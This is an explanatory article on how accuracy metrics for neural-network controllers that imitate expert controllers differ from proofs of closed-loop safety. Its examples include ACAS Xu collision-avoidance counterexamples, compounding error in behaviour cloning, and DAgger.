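# What accuracy metrics can and cannot certify for learned safety-critical controllers

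## What is a learned controller, and what does its reported accuracy measure?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on that system. Control engineers call the physical system, such as an aircraft, a car or an insulin pump, the plant. The plant's state is the set of quantities, such as position and speed, that together with the control input determine what the plant does next. The controller takes in the state and outputs an action, the plant moves to a new state, and the cycle repeats, a thousand times a second in fast systems. The controller and plant running together form a closed loop.

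In a learned controller, the rule is a neural network that engineers fitted to data. Often they already have a human operator, a table or an algorithm that does the job, which they call the expert. They record the expert's action in many states. Then, without involving the plant, they adjust the network until its output in each recorded state is close to the expert's action. This method is called behaviour cloning. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) describes it as supervised regression on the expert's state-action pairs.

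The smallest example worth having uses a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

Here t counts time steps, u is the action, and the safe region is |x| ≤ 1. With no control (u = 0), x grows by 20% a step, so 0.8 becomes 0.96 and then 1.152, which is outside the safe region. Let the expert be u = −0.7x. Substituting gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), so the state halves at every step, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2. This plant is too simple to need a neural network, but it has the same parts as a real one, and a reader can check everything by hand.

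### Why replace a controller that works?

A network is usually trained to copy an expert controller because the expert is too slow. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) studies a battery-powered wrench that drives bolts with rapid hammer blows. The plant's state is four numbers, the angles and angular speeds of the hammer and of the spindle that drives it, and the action is the motor torque. The expert is a model predictive controller. At every step, it solves an optimisation problem on a model of the plant to find the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, applies the first action, and starts again. The wrench needs a new torque command every millisecond. On a desktop processor, the optimiser took 115.9 milliseconds on average, while the network trained to copy it took 0.24 milliseconds on average and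 1.64 in the worst case.

Saving memory is another reason to use a neural network. Engineers can solve the optimisation in advance and store the answers in a lookup table, but *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) notes that these tables grow exponentially with the length of the horizon, until they no longer fit on a small embedded processor. A much-studied aircraft collision-avoidance network also replaces a large table. The 2023 review adds that a well-designed exact predictive controller is guaranteed to be stable and to satisfy its constraints, but the network loses these guarantees unless its designers take special steps to keep them.

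Sometimes there is no formula to speed up or compress. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is far easier for a person to demonstrate than to specify. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), the expert was a human operator who steered a low-cost robot arm through 225 demonstrations of picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket.

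### The usual metrics

Developers keep some recorded pairs out of training and compare the network with the expert on those. Write κ(x) for the expert's action in state x and π(x) for the network's. The imitation error is e(x) = π(x) − κ(x). Over m test states x₁, …, xₘ, the common figures are these:

- Agreement rate: (1/m) Σ 1[π(xᵢ) = κ(xᵢ)], where the bracket counts 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. It suits controllers with a handful of possible actions, such as "climb" or "descend".
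- Mean absolute error: (1/m) Σ |e(xᵢ)|.
- Root mean squared error: √[(1/m) Σ |e(xᵢ)|²]. Squaring gives large errors more weight.
- Largest error found: the maximum of |e(xᵢ)| over the m test states.

The first three are averages over a distribution, which in behaviour cloning is normally the distribution D of states that the expert visits. The mean absolute error therefore estimates E[|e(x)|] with x drawn from D. Cowling's version also averages over the arm's six joints and over all the future steps the robot would carry out before planning again, which is 24 steps for one type of network and 100 for another. Since errors grow with distance into the future, the mean errors of the two network types are not directly comparable.

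A network can have a high average score and still make a sizeable error. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to set the thrust of a simulated one-kilogram drone. Its R² was 0.9999 on 10,000 held-out states. (R² is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared error to the summed squared deviation of the expert's actions from their mean, so 1 is perfect.) Yet on at least one of the 1.23 million training states, the network was wrong by 1.92 newtons, about a fifth of the thrust that keeps the drone hovering. The controller was designed to allow for errors of up to 3 newtons, so this one did no harm. But R² doesn't measure the largest error or how much error the design allows.

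The largest error found depends on which states the developers tested. For a simulated chemical reactor, Alsmeier and colleagues recorded a mean error of 4.76 × 10⁻⁵ over 16,000 evaluations and a largest error of 8.62 × 10⁻⁴, eighteen times the mean. Over the 6.4 million states of the training set, the same network's largest error was 1.38 × 10⁻³. The true maximum may be higher still, because the largest error over a set of tested states is only a lower limit on the worst error. A safety argument requires an upper limit, called a uniform error bound, which is a number ε such that |e(x)| ≤ ε at every state x in a stated region. Deriving ε from samples requires further assumptions about how sharply the expert and the network can change between samples.

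All the metrics in the list are open-loop measures: they compare outputs for given inputs and do not follow what the plant does afterwards.

### What "safe" means

Real plants also suffer disturbances, such as gusts, bumps and sensor noise. Write w(t) for the disturbance at step t, so that the plant under the network's control follows

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)), w(t))

The controller is safe if x(t) stays out of the unsafe set at all later times, for every allowed starting state and every allowed sequence of disturbances. The allowed starting states and disturbances are those in the operating domain, the conditions for which the developers claim safety. This definition doesn't involve averages or comparison with an expert. The claim is false if even one allowed starting state and sequence of disturbances lead x(t) into the unsafe set.

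In the one-number plant, take every x from −1 to 1 as an allowed start and leave disturbances out. The expert is safe, because halving a number between −1 and 1 leaves it between −1 and 1. Now take a contrived network that copies the expert perfectly except when x lies between 0.90 and 0.91, where it outputs zero. Two developers test it. One spreads test states evenly over the safe region. The other records runs of the expert, each with a random start and 20 states long. With large enough test sets, they would report roughly the following:

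| Metric | States spread evenly from −1 to 1 | States from the expert's runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement rate | 99.5% | 99.975% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.0032 | 0.00016 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Largest error found | 0.637 | 0.637 |

From x = 0.905, this network lets the state leave the safe region in one step, reaching 1.086. The scores in the right-hand column are better only because the expert halves the state so quickly that it is never beyond 0.5 after the first step, so a recorded run can touch the bad band only at its start. If the second developer records just 100 runs (2,000 test states), there is a 61% chance that no run starts in the band. If none does, the report shows perfect agreement and zero error on every line.

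### Four gaps

Put the metrics next to the definition of safety and they differ in four ways.

1. The metrics average over states, while safety covers every state. Benazet and colleagues give a mean torque error of 0.093%, a figure their text ties to the successful runs, yet in about 700 of 35,000 simulated runs the network's error reached their 2% limit at some step. That limit was a tolerance on imitation and not a danger line for the wrench, but the mean alone gives no hint that those runs exist.

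2. The test states come from the expert's runs, while in use the network meets the states that its own actions lead to. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this first among the reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores for driving systems disagree, and small errors can also build up as the loop runs. In Cowling's experiment, which covers one task on one arm, two networks scored over the same 50 future steps had nearly equal held-out errors (4.98 and 5.11) and success rates of 38% and 73%; most of the difference came from runs in which the arm never left its rest pose, a failure no demonstration could contain because the operator always moved.

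3. The metrics measure the action, while harm depends on what the plant does with it. In the one-number plant at x = 0.9, an error of +0.6 sends the state to 1.05 and out of the safe region, whereas an error of −0.6 sends it to a harmless −0.15, and every metric above scores the two alike. The machinery between network and plant matters as well: for a simple robot joint with independent random action errors of intensity σ², Seo writes the long-run variance of the position error as σ²α/(2β), where α is the stiffness of the motor controller and β its damping, so doubling the stiffness doubles the variance with no change in the action errors themselves.

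4. The metrics compare the network with the expert, and the expert may be unsafe. Had the expert in the small example been u = −0.1x, the state would grow by 10% a step, and a flawless copy would leave the safe region with an agreement rate of 100%. The wrench's optimiser may exceed its limits on the hammer's travel at a penalty, a common device to make sure that it always returns some answer, and Benazet and colleagues warn that it can settle on a wrong solution when the tool detects a blow late.

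These gaps matter more in some cases than in others. Cowling found that held-out error predicted success well for one network (a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would be perfect) among the robot runs in which the arm started to move. In driving, *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the average distance between planned and recorded paths does not reliably correlate with closed-loop scores. Newer open-loop scores that take safety into account had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop scores, though on only eight methods. A good ranking of methods is useful to a developer because it shows which system does better overall. It does not establish that a system is safe, since the definition of safety concerns the worst case of a single system.

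### Verification and certification

Verification is a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check, that a model of the system satisfies a stated property. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software for such proofs, reduces many control problems to showing that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F may combine the network, the model of the plant and the property. The software returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". For the expert in the one-number plant, the remark about halving is the whole proof. For the contrived network, a verifier should find a counterexample such as x = 0.905, however good the test scores were. A proof of this kind covers only the model and does not show that the model matches the machine.

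Certification is an authority's decision, based on a body of evidence, that a product meets its safety requirements. That evidence may include a proof. Some papers use the word in a mathematical sense that doesn't imply a regulator's approval. Li and colleagues write "certify" to mean "prove", and "certified" in the title of Alsmeier and colleagues' paper refers to a mathematical error bound.

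## Can a network that imitates its expert closely still cause a collision?

A network that imitates its expert closely can still cause a collision in simulation, and the best-known case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to develop to replace the equipment airliners carry now. The system tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft, the ownship, whether to turn. Its decision logic is a very large table. In the 2010s engineers trained neural networks to imitate that table, and *DeepSafe* (2017), a study of such networks' robustness, describes the FAA as exploring a version built from 45 of them. Those networks were early prototypes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the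 operational system as relying on certified tables.

### The table and why engineers compressed it

Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (written τ), and the previous advisory. A grid over these seven has 120 million states. For each state the table holds five scores, one for each possible advisory:

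- clear of conflict, which means that no turn is needed;
- weak left or weak right, a turn at 1.5 degrees per second;
- strong left or strong right, a turn at 3 degrees per second.

Once a second, the system finds the grid point nearest to the measured state and issues the advisory with the highest score. The designers computed the scores by dynamic programming on a probabilistic model of how two aircraft move, weighing collision risk against the nuisance of needless alerts. They therefore optimised the expert's average performance and did not build it to avoid every possible collision.

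The computation produced hundreds of gigabytes of scores. Thinning out the grid where the scores vary smoothly cut this by a factor of 180, but the remaining 600 million numbers still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the target for older avionics at under 120 megabytes, since certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Their network had about 600,000 parameters and needed 2.4 megabytes.

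### How good was the copy?

A network can reproduce the scores well and still get the advisory wrong. In many states the best and second-best advisories have nearly equal scores, so a small error swaps them. When Julian and colleagues trained with ordinary squared error, the network matched the table's advisory in only 72–74% of the states where the table advised a turn. They raised this to 90–94% with an asymmetric loss, which penalized errors more heavily when they scored the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high.

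Across every grid point, the finished network's scores had a root mean squared error of 0.923 relative to the table's. The scores have a standard deviation of about 17.9, so the R² is roughly 0.997. The network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states, or about 2.4 million of the 120 million. That percentage has no sampling error, because the comparison covered the whole grid, but it is an average over states with uneven error rates. The network gave the wrong advisory in 6–10% of the states where the table advised a turn, which is three to five times the rate for the whole grid.

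Julian and colleagues then tested the table and the network in 1.5 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. They measured safety by the probability of a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The probability was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with the network, or 18% lower. The network also alerted slightly less often. They attribute the improvement to behavior between grid points, where the network varies smoothly and the table jumps from one point to the next. In one of their example encounters, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision that the table did not.

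So a disagreement with the expert can be an improvement. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016), reported an earlier version of the comparison that also included "origami" compression, which shrinks the table by merging similar parts. The compressed table becomes less faithful to the original as the merging allows larger differences between those parts.

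| Version of the logic | States where the advisory differs from the table's | Probability of near mid-air collision | Probability of an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original table | 0% | 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 |
| Origami, lowest tolerance | 0.34% | 1.545 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.555 |
| Neural network | 2.07% | 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.531 |
| Origami, higher tolerance | 5.98% | 1.296 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.653 |
| Origami, highest tolerance | 11.61% | 1.554 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.626 |

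The version that disagreed with the table in 6% of states was safer in simulation than the one that disagreed in 0.34%, but it issued more alerts. The version that disagreed in almost 12% was about as risky as the table. A reader could not have ranked these five by safety from the agreement rates alone. Most of the encounters in this test were near misses, and Julian, Lopez and colleagues caution that the network's lower alert rate might not hold over a broader set.

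### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove that the 45-network version was safe over whole encounters. Earlier proofs on these networks concerned single outputs, for example that the network advises a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead.

They made the problem as easy for the system as they could. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps its speed, follows each advisory instantly and turns at exactly the advised rate. The sensors are perfect. Real encounters are harder in all these respects, but bad sensors or slow pilots cannot explain a failure under these conditions. An encounter may begin with any speeds and angles within the networks' training ranges, as long as the aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the distance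 at which the system becomes active.

The method works backward from the collision. In the one-number plant, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), the contrived network outputs zero instead of −0.7x when x is between 0.90 and 0.91. The search starts with the unsafe states, from 1 to 1.2, and finds which states could have led there in one step. If the action was −0.7x, the previous state was beyond 2, which is not an allowed start. If the action was zero, the previous state was between 0.83 and 1. The network outputs zero in that interval only from 0.90 to 0.91, so the search finds the faulty band in one step.

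For aircraft the search needs one more device, because the states are continuous and there are too many to check. Bak and Tran round the state to a grid before it enters the network, which they call quantisation. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, and they can simply run it on each. The search goes as follows:

1. Divide all the near-collision states into cells. Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 cells.
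2. Assume a last advisory for the cell and run the aircraft's equations of motion backwards by one second. While the turn rate is fixed these equations are linear, so the result is the exact set of states that could have led to the cell.
3. Run the network on the rounded states in that set, and keep only those where it does issue the assumed advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none are left, no encounter can end in this cell. If the search gets back beyond 60,760 feet, it has found a complete encounter from an allowed start to a near collision.
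5. Replay that encounter without the rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, make the grid finer and search again.

Bak and Tran prove that repeated refinement ends either with a safety proof for the rounded system or with a near collision in the original one. They usually found counterexamples in the original system within a minute.

The most troubling of these is a tail chase. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second (68 knots), and the intruder comes up from behind at 1,100 feet per second (about 650 knots). Both speeds are within the operating domain. At the start, the aircraft are 61,462 feet apart and the ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path. The published starting state implies that they would pass about 4,300 feet apart if neither turned. For the first few seconds, the network's output is "clear of conflict". At a distance of 54,540 feet, it advises a weak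 right turn, and it keeps advising right turns, weak or strong, for the next 54 seconds. The ownship turns almost 90 degrees into the intruder's path, and the trace ends with the aircraft 254 feet apart.

In another counterexample, the system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. A third lasts 159 seconds and involves a much slower intruder, flying at 390 feet per second. Shortly before the end, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point, the bearing input jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran regard the jump as the likely cause.

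Most of the failures the researchers found involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so they repeated the search with a finer grid and the ownship restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second. The new search covered 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe at those speeds. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, the original system still had a near collision. The proof covers only the networks with rounded inputs, so a manufacturer would have to fly that version for the proof to apply. It also covers only speeds of roughly 590–710 knots, which are faster than an airliner cruises. Finally, it checks for collisions only once a second, but two aircraft closing head-on at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second.

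### Would random simulation have found these cases?

Bak and Tran also tested the networks by brute force, drawing the starting angles and speeds uniformly from the whole operating domain. They ran 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the 2018 evaluation, and repeated the test 100 times in each of two settings.

A batch of 1.5 million encounters contained on average 17.07 near collisions when both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07 when they were closing vertically. At the lower rate, a batch has about a 93% chance of containing no near collisions, so a developer who ran one such batch would most likely have reported a perfect record for a system with known counterexamples.

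Random runs also gave a misleading picture of which speeds are dangerous. In the same-altitude setting, the unsafe runs had a mean intruder speed of 997.8 feet per second and a mean ownship speed of 133.4. Bak and Tran write that slow intruders and fast ownships dominated the unsafe runs, but their figures show the reverse. Among the 150 million same-altitude runs, no unsafe one had an intruder slower than 927.6 or an ownship faster than 452.3. The backward search, however, found same-altitude collisions with an intruder at 390.1 and with an ownship at 881.6. An engineer who had only the random runs might have concluded that keeping the ownship above 500 feet per second would prevent collisions.

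### How can the risk fall while new collisions appear?

Developers usually judge a collision-avoidance system by simulating many encounters with and without it, and comparing the number of near collisions. The system can prevent some, fail to prevent others, and create some that would not have happened. The totals are then:

near collisions without the system = unprevented + prevented

near collisions with the system = unprevented + created

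The risk falls whenever the system prevents more near collisions than it causes. Suppose that 100 encounters in a large set end in a near collision without the system. If the system prevents 90 of them and causes 5 new ones, 15 remain, so the risk is down by 85%. That is a large benefit, but the system caused five of the remaining near collisions. The tail chase is also a near collision that the system causes, and Bak and Tran use it to criticise the metric.

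The same sum applies when a network replaces a table. The 2018 probabilities come to 155 near collisions per million encounters for the table and 127 for the network. The difference, about 27 before rounding, is the number the network removed minus the number it added. The network could have removed about 27 and added none, or removed all 155 and added 127 different ones. Julian and colleagues describe two encounters in which the network did better, but their results table gives only the totals.

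The results also depend on which encounters are simulated. Julian and colleagues drew theirs from a statistical model of real air traffic, in which a 650-knot aircraft chasing a 68-knot drone in a straight line must be very rare. Even a collision in such a rare encounter adds almost nothing to an average. Weighting encounters by how often they occur is the right way to estimate the expected number of accidents, but it cannot show that the system is safe throughout its stated speed range. Julian and colleagues do not claim that it does. They write that simulations cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state, and suggest formal proof as the next step.

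### Did imitation error cause the collisions?

Even taken together, the two results do not fully support the claim that a network with 98% agreement flew into the path of another aircraft.

The 2.02% figure is for a single large network, not the small networks that Bak and Tran tested. The large network took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. They don't report a root mean squared error or a policy error for the small networks, but they do report collision risks from 10 million encounters, using a revised table. The first set of small networks had a collision risk 25% higher than the table's (1.846 × 10⁻⁴ against 1.472 × 10⁻⁴). The risk fell to 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ only after two changes to the training data. These results may not apply to the networks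 Bak and Tran tested either, since the small networks in the 2018 paper have 45 units per layer and the ones in the 2022 paper have 50.

The closest thing to a measured accuracy for the public networks is a 2026 comparison by Boniol and colleagues of five of the 45 networks with lookup tables. Agreement was 92–99% in states where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but only 57–70% in states that called for a turn. If these figures are right, the small networks were much worse copies than the large one in the states where a wrong advisory matters most. However, these tables have about 90 million states for each previous advisory, so they are not the 120-million-state table of 2018, and a difference between versions could account for part of the gap. Boniol and colleagues also don't say whether they tested each network only at the value of τ for which it was trained.

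Bak and Tran never ran the original table on their encounters. The table also had near collisions in the 2018 simulations, and it might turn the ownship into the intruder's path in the tail chase too. If so, the network accurately reproduced a bad decision. The counterexamples probably have different causes. The slow ownship turned at once and still could not escape, which suggests that the 60,760-foot range is too short, and the table may well share that limit. The jump in the bearing looks more like a problem with the network, because a table can store the same scores at −180 and +180 degrees. The full system in the 2018 paper also adjusted the network's scores, partly to stop alerts from ending too early, but Bak and Tran's closed loop has no such step. Replaying each counterexample with the table used to train the networks, and with those adjustments included, would answer most of these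 questions.

The counterexamples show that these prototype networks, used on their own, are unsafe in parts of the domain they were trained for, even under assumptions that favoured them.

### Later work on the same networks

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, tested the 45 networks in batches of a million random encounters. With every starting quantity varied and the intruder flying straight at the same altitude, the collision rate was 0.0008%, or 8 in a million, close to the earlier rate of about 11 in a million. When the intruder held a constant turn, the rate rose to between 0.041% and 0.060%, depending on the turn. (The table caption calls these figures collisions per million, but the column headings give percentages, and only percentages fit the 2022 results.) Assuming a straight-flying intruder was therefore generous to the networks. Sheikhi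 and Bak considered a proof over the whole domain beyond the tools available in 2023.

Proofs over small parts of the domain have succeeded. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proved ten scenarios safe for the five networks that handle aircraft at the same altitude. Each scenario had fixed speeds and a starting position uncertain by 5,000 feet in one direction and 200 in the other, and they note that the scenarios do not cover the whole state space. One of the ten is a tail chase, with the ownship at 463 feet per second and the intruder at 900. This does not contradict Bak and Tran, whose ownship was four times slower. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had earlier proved safety for a simplified horizontal system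 with both speeds fixed, and for a vertical one. When Bak and Tran tried those same fixed speeds on the original, larger networks, they proved the rounded version safe in about a minute, so the difficulty is in covering all the speeds.

Other researchers have tried to eliminate the imitation error. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables without loss by storing repeated patterns of decisions only once, but they keep only the winning advisory and drop the scores, which the original design uses to average over uncertain measurements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes a network paired with a small table of all the grid points where the network is wrong. This method has so far been applied only to simplified open-source versions of the system. Both methods match the original table's advice at every grid point, including any where that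 advice is bad.

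## Why can small imitation errors grow once the network is in charge?

Engineers could compare the ACAS Xu network with its table at every grid point, including states that few flights would reach. Recordings of an expert at work cover far fewer states. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain many examples of staying on course and few of getting back to it.

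Suppose a network trained on those recordings steers slightly too far left. The car is now closer to the edge than it was in any recorded drive, and the network must choose an action without an example to follow. Its next error is likely to be larger, and that error takes the car further out. Researchers call the difference between the training states and the states met in use "distribution shift", and the growth of error along a run "compounding error".

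### One mistake, then lost

Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed the case in which actions are discrete choices, such as "left" or "right". *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) summarises their argument. While the network is in states that the expert would visit, it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, so ε is a rate of mistakes, not a limit on their size. After its first wrong action it is lost, and every remaining step counts as bad.

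The first mistake comes at step t if the network gets t − 1 steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). The run then has T − t + 1 bad steps, where T is its length. The expected number of bad steps is therefore

Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (T − t + 1), summed over t = 1, …, T

When εT is small, (1 − ε)^(t−1) stays close to 1, and the sum is roughly ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1), or about εT²/2. A run twice as long has twice as many chances of a first mistake, and that mistake affects twice as many steps on average.

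Suppose a network has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step on the expert's states (ε = 0.001), and a run lasts 100 steps (T = 100). If every step from the first mistake onward is bad, the expected number of bad steps is 4.9. This is 49 times the εT = 0.1 expected if each mistake affected only its own step, so a network with 99.9% agreement can do much worse than that rate suggests. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and the rest have an average of 51 bad steps each. The quadratic growth levels off once most runs contain a mistake, because a run can't have more than T bad steps. At T = 1,000, the expected number is 368, while the quadratic approximation εT²/2 gives 500.

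The T² cannot be improved if only ε is known. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, cite a three-state problem that Ross and Bagnell used to show this. But *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a single recorded run is enough to learn the expert perfectly in that example. The bound converts a given mistake rate into a number of bad steps and does not cover how much data it takes to reach that rate.

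If each step can add a penalty of up to one unit, the standard analysis of behaviour cloning gives a total penalty that grows as T²/n, where T is the number of steps in a run and n is the number of recorded runs. Foster and colleagues proved that the total grows only as T/n when the network is trained with the logarithmic loss, which scores it by how little probability it gave to the expert's action. If the total penalty for a run has a fixed cap, their result does not depend on the run's length.

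If a candidate network departs from the expert somewhere in 1% of runs, 500 recorded runs have a 99% chance of including one that exposes it, whether each run lasts 10 steps or 10,000. The number of runs needed rises only with the logarithm of the number of candidates to rule out. This result assumes a deterministic expert, one network for all time steps, and a set of candidates that includes an exact copy of the expert. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the network's shortfall against its expert did not grow with the length of the run.

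### A continuous action is never exactly right

Both results depend on the network choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. It can do that when the choice is between "left" and "right", but with a steering angle it may output 2.31 degrees when the expert chose 2.30. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of learning a curve of limited steepness. From n exact samples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the curve, but in the worst case its output almost never equals the true value. With continuous actions, the outcome therefore depends on how the plant responds to many small errors.

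Here is an illustration with a single coordinate:

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t)

The expert always applies u = 0, and every recorded run starts at x = 0 and stays there. Suppose the network has learned u = 0.2x. At x = 0 it outputs 0, so its error on the data is exactly zero by every metric in the first section. With the network in control, the closed loop is x(t+1) = 1.1x(t), so a disturbance of 0.001 grows by 10% a step and passes 1 at step 73. Under the expert, the same disturbance would have shrunk below 0.000001 by that step.

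Even a million more recordings of x = 0 would not help, because u = 0.2x, u = 0 and u = −0.2x all fit them equally well. The plant returns to zero when left alone, so the instability comes from the feedback loop it forms with the network.

### Two plants with identical recordings

In this example, a cautious designer could make the network do nothing in unfamiliar states. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some problems have no such safe default. Their main theorem covers plants that are exponentially stable both on their own and under the expert's control, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The learner has n recorded runs, does not know the plant's equations, and must return a "simple" network. A simple network has no memory of earlier states, its average output varies smoothly with the current state, and any random noise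 in its actions has the same distribution in every state.

For a certain family of such problems, a learner can bring the error on the expert's states down to the order of δ, which shrinks as n grows. Yet for any learning algorithm that returns a simple network, there is at least one problem in the family where the expected extra cost of letting the network run is at least a constant times

min{1.05^T · δ, 1/(ML²)}

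L limits how steeply the network's output changes, and M limits how sharply it bends. The factor 1.05^T grows from about 131 at T = 100 to about 17,000 at T = 200. The second term caps the bound. The theorem also applies to any other method that learns only from the recordings, including reinforcement learning.

At the heart of the proof are two plants, each with its own expert. The state has two coordinates. In the recordings that matter, x₂ varies while x₁ stays at zero, and along x₂ the two plants and their experts behave identically. Nothing in the data distinguishes them. Both experts respond to x₂ in a way that cancels its effect on x₁, so a network that copies this response leaves x₁ to evolve on its own. Let a·x₁ be the network's response to x₁, which it has never seen move. With one choice of the construction's free parameter (μ = 0.4), the two loops are:

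- plant 1: x₁(t+1) = (1.4 + a)x₁(t)
- plant 2: x₁(t+1) = (−0.9 + a)x₁(t)

A disturbance dies out only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. This requires a < −0.4 in plant 1 and a > −0.1 in plant 2, so no single value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so the disturbance grows by 15% a step in either plant. The true experts use a = −1.4 in plant 1 and a = 0.9 in plant 2. Each value brings x₁ to zero in one step in its own plant but destabilises the other.

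Both plants would stay stable with no control input. In plant 1, the effect of x₂ on x₁ offsets the factor of 1.4, and copying the expert's response to x₂ removes that effect. The initial errors that then grow come from other runs, which start in a region where the expert follows a curve that finite data can only approximate.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated this construction. During a single training run of ordinary behaviour cloning, the held-out error fell while the network got worse at controlling the system. Random actions did better than every learned network they tried. Selecting the version with the lowest held-out error would therefore have favoured worse controllers.

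This is a worst case over problems constructed to produce it, and it does not show that a typical robot behaves this way. It also assumes that the plant is unknown. An engineer who knows the plant's equations can reject any network that fails to stabilise it. An expert such as the impact wrench's predictive controller already contains a plant model, but demonstrations by a human driver do not include one. The result is harsher for plants that are unstable on their own. The factor becomes 2^T, and it applies to every algorithm that learns only from expert recordings, including those that return networks with memory or elaborate randomness, provided that the state has enough dimensions.

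Dropping any one of the three restrictions on simple networks (smoothness, no memory, uniform noise) makes the construction for stable plants fail. For example, the plant x(t+1) = ±1.5x(t) + u(t) has a fixed but unknown sign. A controller that alternates between u = −1.5x and u = 1.5x brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two inputs cancels the ±1.5x term. Choosing between them by coin toss also works in most runs, but it is poorly suited to a safety case because each wrong toss triples the state. After five steps, one run in 32 has had no correct toss, and its state is 243 times further from zero than it began.

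Diffusion policies, a popular type of robot controller, build each action by refining random noise, so the spread of their actions can depend on the state. They did better than ordinary behaviour cloning on the difficult plant, and better still when they carried out several actions at a time.

The training data can also limit how fast errors grow. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that under plain behaviour cloning, closed-loop error grows at most in proportion to T if the expert keeps the plant stable and its recorded states are spread smoothly in every direction.

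### Collecting data where the network goes wrong

The best-known method of obtaining better data is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's recorded runs.
2. Let the network control the plant, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
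4. Add the answers to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

In the illustration with u = 0.2x, the first disturbed run passes through the states 0.001, 0.0011 and so on, and the expert outputs 0 at each one. The training loss now includes an error that the original data didn't reveal. The retrained network doesn't need to match the expert exactly, since any response between 0 and 0.1x makes the disturbance shrink.

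DAgger's guarantee replaces the T² in the behaviour-cloning bound with μT, as *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarises it. Here μ is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (It is unrelated to the μ in the two-plant construction.) When the expert can repair any single mistake within a few steps, μ is small and the total cost grows in proportion to T. The guarantee is weakest when one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, because μ is then as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

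The guarantee also concerns expected cost, so it doesn't rule out a rare state in which the network fails. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, methods that query the expert cannot improve on behaviour cloning. The procedure can also be hard to carry out. In step 3, a table or an optimiser can supply the expert's action automatically, but a human driver has to say how they would have steered in a situation they didn't create. Step 2 puts a half-trained network in control, so for an aircraft or an insulin pump it has to be done in simulation.

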